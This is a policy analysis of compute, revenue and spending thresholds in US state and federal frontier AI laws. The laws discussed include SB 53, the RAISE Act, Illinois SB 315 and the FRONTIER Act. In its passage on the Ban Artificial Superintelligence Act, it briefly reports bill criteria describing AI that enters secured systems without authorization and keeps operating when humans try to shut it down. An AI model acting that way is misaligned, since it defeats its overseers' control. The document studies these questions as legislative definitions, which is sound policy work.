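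The choice of trigger would matter much more if the law required testing and emergency shutdowns. Under SB 53, a startup that the law covers unnecessarily may only have to publish a short report, and a capable developer that the law misses avoids only disclosure. Under the stronger duties, the startup could face costs it can't afford, and the capable developer would escape the state's main means of stopping a dangerous model.

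## What triggers did New York and Illinois choose?

New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds as California. A frontier model takes more than 10^26 operations to train, and a large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois used these thresholds from the start. New York first passed a test based on a developer's training spending rather than its revenue, but replaced it before it took effect.

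### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature finished SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its computing cost more than $5 million. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer," meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

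That last test describes the developer rather than any single model, so New York had written a company-level spending trigger. It was far narrower than the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Their threshold of $1 billion a year would count spending on all kinds of AI research, whereas New York counted only the computing for a frontier model's final training run. New York's trigger excluded abandoned runs, small experiments and salaries. A developer that spent $90 million on each of three large models would have had a total of zero, because none cost enough to count as a frontier model.

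The $100 million total also had little effect on which companies were covered. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than that on it, so the total only mattered for companies that distilled other developers' models. A startup that spent $6 million on distilling one would have had a frontier model, but it would have needed 17 such models to count as a large developer. The distillation clause therefore brought in few new companies. Its main effect was to extend the duties of developers already covered to their smaller models, down to about 7×10^24 operations at the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used.

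Developers were to calculate the cost from average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. This addressed one weakness of spending tests, since a developer that owned its chips, or got a discount from a cloud company that had invested in it, would get the same figure as one paying full price. But the figure was not necessarily what the developer had spent, so a regulator could not have checked it against the developer's accounts. It was closer to a second count of operations than to a measure of the company's budget.

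### What survived the amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. Her approval memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that she signed on the basis of the legislature's agreement to change the act. New York makes such changes through a "chapter amendment," a second bill that revises a newly signed law. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

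Law firms and trade publications have since disagreed about how much of the original trigger remains. A National Law Review article says the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause remain alongside the new revenue test. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* still describes per-model and total spending thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of the law matches California's.

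MultiState is right. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article that the 2025 act created and replaces it, so an old clause survives only if the new article repeats it. The new article omits the cost test, the distillation clause and the total-spending test. It uses California's two definitions, which don't depend on what a model cost to train. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

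Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition correctly but misstates the old one, saying it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That was the definition in the New York State Senate's first print of the bill. In the version that passed, the $5 million figure appears only in the distillation clause.

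These mistakes could lead a developer that spent $84 million on a training run of 1.2×10^26 operations to conclude that it had no duties in New York, when it will be a frontier developer there.

The 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amendment kept this exemption but limited it to institutions in New York State and added Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for research. The exemption matters more than it used to, because a private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. If it trained a frontier model, it would be classed with the largest AI companies on revenue alone. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out, and Illinois's act doesn't either.

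### Trading a spending test for a revenue test

Four hypothetical developers show who gained and who lost. The costs are again based on Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations. "All duties" means every duty in that version of the law.

| Developer | Act as passed in 2025 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and one run of 2×10^26 operations, costing $140 million | All duties | Basic duties |
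| Startup with $20 million in revenue and one run of 1.2×10^26 operations, costing $84 million | No duties | Basic duties |
| Established company with $2 billion in revenue and one run of 1.2×10^26 operations, costing $84 million | No duties | All duties |
| Laboratory with $80 million in revenue, $2 billion in research spending and no run above 6×10^25 operations | No duties | No duties |

The first row shows the main loss. A developer with rich investors and few customers can train a very large model, and the spending test would have given it the same duties as Google. The second and third rows show gains, which should grow over time because the old cost floor, like SB 1047's, would have exempted ever larger models. The last row shows that the loss was limited, because New York's spending test applied only to developers that had already crossed the compute threshold and would never have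 covered a laboratory that spent billions on smaller models.

New York's new law also replaces each developer's own estimate with a figure that accountants already audit. It covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, while the old definition covered only developers that had already trained one.

The losses beyond the first row are smaller. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and the new article doesn't add the computing that went into the larger model it learned from. The 2025 act also transferred a developer's responsibilities to anyone who bought the full rights to its frontier model. The new article has no equivalent rule and defines a frontier developer by who did the training, so a company that buys a finished model outright may have no duties for it.

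Hochul's amendment also made the duties lighter. The 2025 act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Leaving a well-funded startup out of the upper tier therefore matters less than it would have under the 2025 act.

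### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds with almost the same wording as New York's law. It differs slightly in that it covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model, while New York's law covers a person who "has trained" one. A developer that had stopped training large models might argue that the Illinois law no longer applied to it, though a court could well reject such a literal reading.

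The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement applies to large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on its safety framework and public reports, and assesses its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

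Illinois's audit requirement is fully a company-level duty, since the auditor examines how the organization works rather than testing a model. Capitol News Illinois reports that some in the industry, including TechNet, contested the provision during debate. New York's amended law contains no audit requirement, although the same article says the state requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough.

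In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit obligations begin a year later. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer that earned $600 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027 would have to file in 2027 but would not be subject to the first round of audits.

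### Tiers, look-back and updates

The three laws are close enough to compare line by line.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
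| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First official report that can recommend changes to the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York and Illinois both copied California's two tiers and its gap in enforcement. Their fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers.

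All three states also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so one figure settles a developer's status in all of them. But a company with $510 million in revenue in 2028 would become large on January 1, 2029, perhaps before its accountants had finalized that figure. Illinois gives it until April to arrange an audit but no grace period for publishing its framework.

One improvement on California's law is that New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public will be able to see which companies accept that they are above both thresholds. The lists won't include frontier developers in the basic tier.

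No agency in either state can change the thresholds itself. New York has given its regulator the most power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably clarify how to count operations, but it couldn't change the $500 million figure, which is in the statute. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can only recommend changes. An earlier Illinois General Assembly bill, SB 3312, would have directed a different department to review the definitions specifically, but the enacted law calls only for "recommended updates to this Act, if any."

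### What the states gain from one line

A common trigger saves developers from having to work out their status under three different definitions. It also gives the states more influence than any of them would have alone. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, because the companies concerned offer their models nationwide. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, published a voluntary governance framework designed to match the three laws. That is consistent with a national standard, but OpenAI is only one company, and it has an obvious interest in avoiding fifty different sets of rules.

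The common threshold may also lead developers to follow one state's stricter duties in the others. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Illinois's audits could have effects beyond Illinois, because a company will probably write one safety framework for all three states. Any fault an Illinois audit finds would then also be in the framework used in California and New York.

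In an October 2026 comparison for AEI of the three laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a fair defense of the transparency duties, but it counts against the trigger, which is itself a prescriptive rule with a fixed number. Three legislatures have now adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so a capable developer below it escapes all three laws. Correcting the error would take three new statutes, after official reviews that begin in three different years.

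The duties are likely to diverge across states before the trigger does. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the governor's November proposals include emergency shutdown authority over AI, which neither the New York nor the Illinois act provides. A later New York State Senate bill would have the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. It would apply to large frontier developers as the law already defines them, so it would add to the duties of companies above the $500 million line without moving the line.

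## What triggers do the federal proposals use?

The first major federal draft of 2026 copied the states' two thresholds, and the bill that grew out of it replaced one of them. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the draft, a discussion version of the Great American AI Act. Its trigger combined 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards.

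Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the compute threshold but ranked the developers above it mainly by how much they spend on AI.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its tiers only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the two upper tiers, a company must also meet both a revenue test and a spending test. The amounts are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

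| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Because these are three-year totals, a developer can reach the large tier by averaging about $17 million a year in revenue, a thirtieth of the states' threshold, and about $333 million a year in AI spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would require three times as much spending in a single year. This revenue test is so low that it excludes few serious developers except laboratories that have barely begun to sell anything.

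The bill recalculates each developer's status on the first day of every month. A developer that passed both tests on February 10 would become large on March 1 and, once the law was fully in force, would have until May 30 to publish its safety framework. In California, a developer that passed the revenue threshold on the same day would not become large until the following January.

The three-year window also keeps developers in a tier for longer. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a month on AI throughout 2028 and nothing afterward. If its revenue stays high enough, it remains large until April 2031, when the total for the preceding 36 months falls to $900 million.

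The table uses six hypothetical developers to show how the tiers differ from those in the state laws. It assumes each company's annual figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Largest training run | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $5 billion | 8×10^26 operations | Large | Very large |
| $60 billion (a retailer) | $100 million | 2×10^26 | Large | Basic |
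| $20 million | $300 million | 2×10^26 | Basic | Basic |
| $80 million | $2 billion | 2×10^26 | Basic | Large |
| None | $2 billion | 2×10^26 | Basic | Basic |
| $80 million | $2 billion | 6×10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test moves the retailer down a tier and the laboratory with $80 million in revenue up a tier. Both changes make sense if the heavier duties are meant for companies seriously trying to build advanced AI. The last two rows are less satisfactory, because a laboratory with no sales stays out of the upper tiers however much it spends, and one that stays below the compute threshold isn't covered by the law at all.

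The largest developers should easily reach the top tier. OpenAI's reported revenue and total costs in 2025 alone were each more than double the required amount. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the $5 billion threshold. Adding salaries and spending from the rest of the 36 months to its computing costs for those six months would probably bring its development spending above $10 billion.

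The definition of spending isn't limited to general-purpose AI, so a carmaker's spending on driving software would count. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on such software over three years and then trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would exclude the spending on driving software.

The definition of an affiliate, by contrast, is oddly narrow. It refers only to control "through an intermediary," so read literally, it would cover a company that a parent controls through a holding company but not one that the parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by adding "directly or indirectly."

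### What each tier must do

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Duties it adds |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Make no knowingly false statement in a model report. |
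| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with it. Register with the department and pay a fee. Send the department summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. |
| Very large frontier developer | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge continuously whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months. |

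The upper tiers differ mainly in what the outside reviewer examines. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. A very large developer's verifier must also decide whether that framework keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

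A small developer's model report may contain little about danger. The report must include the results of risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework, but developers in the basic tier don't have to write a framework. A startup without one could therefore publish much the same information as it would in California.

The bill closes an enforcement gap in the state laws. State fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large developers, while the federal fine of up to $1 million applies to every frontier developer. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a startup that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

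The strongest power in the bill depends only on the compute threshold, not on the developer's revenue or spending. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, or less if the Secretary ruled quickly after a hearing or issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison.

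Unless it says otherwise, a suspension order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, including small ones. But the Secretary could not use this power against a developer that had never crossed 10^26, even if its model were just as dangerous.

### Why did the sponsors switch to spending?

The sponsors have given a reason for basing coverage on research spending, but they have not fully explained the change from the June draft. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Another co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft.

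Franklin also said that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That describes the upper tiers reasonably well but not the basic tier, which would include any startup that trained a model above the threshold.

Neither statement explains why the sponsors kept a revenue test. It may be meant to spare laboratories that have no income to pay auditors, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can presumably afford an audit. Removing the $50 million test would extend coverage to the laboratory with no sales without affecting the retailer.

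### Thresholds that can only rise

Unlike the three state laws, the bill would let an agency change the thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them.

This conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. But if a model trained with 3×10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

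The power to raise the thresholds is still useful, because a growing number of ordinary models will exceed 10^26 and inflation will slowly reduce the real value of the spending tests. But a regulator that can only raise the thresholds can remove companies from coverage but not add them, so it will tend to make the law narrower over time.

### Anthropic's formula and Sacks's objection

Anthropic suggested research spending as a trigger a year before the FRONTIER Act. Its July 2025 transparency framework gave two example thresholds for limiting a law to large developers: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The California committee adopted the revenue figure that month but not the spending figure.

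In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that combined a compute test with a size test. A company could meet the size test with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Counting only AI revenue would exclude the retailer. The framework would cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing, as long as it passed the compute test. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so it would leave that laboratory in its basic tier.

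David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that was reported in October 2026. He argued that a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover startups. On compute alone, he is right, because a training run of that size costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, which many startups could afford.

But if a law also has a size test, crossing the compute threshold isn't enough to bring a startup under it. Under Anthropic's June formula, a startup that spent $7 million on a training run would be covered only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. A bill with the same formula would resolve Sacks's objection if the size test applied to every duty. If the bill instead had a basic tier for everyone above the compute threshold, as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do, his objection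 would be sound for that tier.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would also cover the laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and trains nothing above 6×10^25 operations, as well as a model such as GPT-5, which probably fell between the two thresholds. Sacks's objection leaves out this advantage. If all duties depended on a strict size test, a low compute threshold would mainly exclude large companies that don't train advanced models, and the size test would determine which of the others were regulated. In practice, that is close to the company trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

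### Proposals with other triggers

Some Democrats would use very different triggers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest.

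The $1 billion figure therefore decides who grants the charter rather than who needs one. Coverage depends on the term "AI company," which the framework doesn't define. On a broad reading, the law could cover a two-person firm that sells a chatbot. Under the valuation test, a successful funding round might also leave a growing startup needing an act of Congress to continue operating.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses a trigger based on capabilities. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization,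 and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

These criteria relate more directly to the danger than revenue or compute does, and they would cover an efficient model from a small company. They are also harder to apply, because a model that helps write code for its developer's next training run arguably accelerates AI research already. Whether the bill covered such a model would depend largely on how it combined its criteria and how strictly an agency interpreted them. Developers would also have a reason not to test for the abilities that the criteria describe.

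### Would federal law displace the state triggers?

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would leave the state triggers with very little effect. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the section targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect existing laws.

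Some state duties would probably survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation against safety staff doesn't fit any of the three areas, so California's definition of a frontier developer would still determine which employees the ban protects. That protection would matter because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, an omission that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in July. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules.

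The ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties would apply only to developers above 10^26 operations. A developer below that threshold would have no federal duties in the three areas, and no state could impose new ones, even if the federal trigger was badly chosen. For example, Section 9 would probably prevent California from adding research spending as a separate way to qualify for SB 53.

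Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would preempt state law as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, they might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework under either state or federal law. They would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but Congress could remove the doubt by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

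The June draft instead had a preemption clause that would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing it. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill used the states' thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

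The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date. Reports sometimes confuse the two versions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Fiefia criticizing a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act," but that provision comes from the June draft.

### The November rewrite

Trahan has since moved away from the July bill's approach to state law. On November 19, she released a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

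A federal floor would need a way to compare laws with different triggers. California puts the retailer in its upper tier and the laboratory with $80 million in revenue in its lower one, while the July bill does the reverse, so neither law is more protective for every company. If courts compared the laws as a whole, the result would be hard to predict. If they compared the laws company by company, California's heavier duties could survive for the retailer while federal law set the minimum for the laboratory. Developers would then have to work out their status under both systems, which a single national standard was supposed to prevent.

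None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Jayapal's charter plan was still a framework. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill in both chambers in September. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but the House had not passed it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced.

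Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be in the House. President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast notes that neither the order nor the related federal proposals are statutes. The state triggers therefore remain in place for now. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the spending tiers could still change.

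## Do company-level triggers stay accurate for longer?

Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted that a company trigger would need updating much less often than a model trigger, because frontier companies and their spending would change more slowly than their models. The evidence since 2023 supports them on the companies, as the same few have kept setting records. It supports them much less on spending, because the companies' finances have grown so quickly that a fixed dollar amount also goes out of date.

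### Many leading models, three companies

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release on March 14, 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Judging by Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built all of them, and OpenAI set at least one record every year.

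A looser definition of the frontier would include more companies. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, matched the score of OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had already moved ahead with o3-pro. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April 2026, when the record was 157.9. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and at times by as little as four months.

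Some of these leads are too small to be certain. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but it is 0.3 points behind in Epoch's later table. This uncertainty matters little for a company trigger, because both developers had set records before.

### Would the thresholds have covered the record-setters?

A simple back-test is to check whether each company that set a record would have met two thresholds that year. The first is California's threshold of $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The second, from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, is $1 billion in AI research spending, either in the preceding year or planned for the current one. For the current year, the test uses actual spending instead of planned spending.

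Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. Adding the operating loss to revenue gives total operating costs, which set an upper limit on research spending. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

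OpenAI's figures are less official because they come from leaked documents, described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report with similar totals for 2025. OpenAI's figures for 2022 and 2023 are missing. All revenue in this table is booked revenue rather than a run rate, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year.

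| Year | Company and a record-setting model | Revenue in preceding year | Over $500 million? | AI spending in preceding year; same year | Over $1 billion in either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI (GPT-4) | No data | Almost certainly not | No data; no data | Unknown |
| 2024 | OpenAI (o1) | No data | Unknown | No data; $7.81 billion | Yes |
| 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | $41 million | No | At most $592 million; about $2.4 billion on compute | Almost certainly |
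| 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5) | $3.7 billion | Yes | $7.81 billion; $19.18 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Far above the threshold | Yes | No separate figure | Almost certainly |
| 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro) | $13.07 billion | Yes | $19.18 billion; no full-year data | Yes |
| 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, disputed) | $4.59 billion | Yes | $7.33 billion on compute; $8.95 billion on compute in six months | Almost certainly |

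The spending threshold probably covers six of the seven cases, and the seventh is unknown. The revenue threshold covers only four and misses Anthropic in 2024. It almost certainly misses OpenAI in 2023 too, because ChatGPT was public for only one month of 2022.

On the available estimates, the compute threshold of 10^26 operations does worse than either. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all set records, but Epoch estimates that each took less than 10^26 operations to train. The three models above the threshold in Epoch's index data (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) never led the index. However, most of the record-setters have no compute estimate, so some may well have been above the threshold. It's also unfair to count GPT-4 as a failure of the threshold, since the government chose 10^26 to exclude models that already existed.

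This test covers only seven cases from three companies. It also counts the leaders that a threshold would miss but not the companies it would cover unnecessarily, such as retailers and banks under a revenue threshold alone.

### The hard case of Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on February 29, 2024. The company's revenue in the preceding year was about a twelfth of California's threshold. It had spent $592 million on everything, so it could not have met the $1 billion test on past spending either.

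Anthropic would have needed to qualify based on its plans for 2024. Its total operating costs that year were $3.37 billion, including about $2.4 billion for compute and infrastructure. Some of that compute served customers, but they paid Anthropic only $386 million in 2024, so it very likely spent at least $1 billion on research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would therefore have covered the release of Claude 3 Opus if Anthropic had already budgeted enough by February. It might still have missed most of the training, much of which must have happened in 2023. A threshold of $1 billion was apparently too high to identify every leading company that year. The words "plans to spend" partly compensate for this, because a law that counted only past spending would have left Anthropic out until January 2025.

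### How long can a fast-growing company go uncovered?

The delay is longer under a revenue test. Suppose California's $500 million test for its upper tier had applied without the compute test from the start of 2024. This table tracks Anthropic until it would have counted as large. The run rates come from Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*.

| Date | What had happened | Revenue that decided its status | Large? |
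|---|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Released Claude 3 Opus | $41 million in 2023 | No |
| June 20, 2024 | Released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another record-setter | $41 million in 2023 | No |
| End of March 2025 | Reached a run rate of $2 billion | $386 million in 2024 | No |
| End of May 2025 | Reached a run rate of $3 billion | $386 million in 2024 | No |
| June 30, 2025 | Had booked $1.16 billion in six months | $386 million in 2024 | No |
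| January 1, 2026 | Had booked $4.59 billion in 2025 | $4.59 billion in 2025 | Yes |

Anthropic would have been classed as a large developer 22 months after it first set a record. In 2025 its revenue was more than nine times the threshold, while the law still classed it as a smaller developer.

If a test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose revenue grows by a factor of g in a year can earn almost g times the threshold before the test covers it. A company with $499 million in revenue in 2027 and ten times as much in 2028 would not count as large until January 1, 2029. The lag hardly matters for an ordinary business growing by 10 percent a year.

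The problem should shrink as AI companies mature, but it hasn't gone away. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Even that slower rate would multiply its revenue by 4.7 if it continued for a year. Anthropic is already far above the threshold, so the lag no longer matters in its case, but it will matter for the next company that grows this fast.

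### Dollar amounts go out of date too

Anthropic's revenue for all of 2024 was less than $500 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, or $500 million roughly every three days for Anthropic and every five for OpenAI. The Straits Times notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Both are still above the $500 million threshold, but exceeding it is now very weak evidence that a company is one of the leaders.

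Spending has grown quickly as well. OpenAI's research and development costs rose about 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. A company that spent $1 billion a year would have spent about an eighth as much as OpenAI in 2024 and a twentieth as much in 2025. If OpenAI's spending grew at the same rate for two more years, that company would be spending less than 1 percent as much. This extrapolates from a single year, and growth may slow, but a fixed threshold will gradually cover more companies that are well behind the frontier.

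A spending threshold can also come to cover more companies over time, much as a compute threshold comes to cover ordinary models, but the consequences are milder. However cheap computing gets, a startup must still spend $1 billion to cross a $1 billion threshold, and a company with that much money can afford to write a safety report. The main burden falls on the regulator, which has more companies to supervise and less time for each.

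A spending threshold also stays accurate for longer than a training-compute threshold when training becomes more efficient. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's research spending more than doubled in the year it released both. As long as a developer is competing for the lead, it has a strong incentive to spend any savings from cheaper training on more experiments or a better model.

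A spending threshold could become less accurate if AI systems took over much of the research, because a company might then need fewer highly paid researchers, and a small laboratory might catch up on a modest budget. One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for distrusting compute thresholds is that automated research might find architectures that need less training compute. Such architectures could also weaken a spending threshold if they let newcomers reach the frontier cheaply. So far, though, every company that set a record on Epoch's index spent at least $1 billion that year or the year before, except possibly OpenAI in 2023, the one case that cannot be checked.

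### How could lawmakers keep a company trigger up to date?

Indexing the threshold to inflation is the simplest remedy but the least effective. At 3 percent inflation, a $500 million threshold would rise to about $580 million after five years. That would keep the threshold from falling in real terms, but it would make little difference in an industry whose largest companies can double their research budgets in a year. Indexing also would not shorten the delay in covering a fast-growing company.

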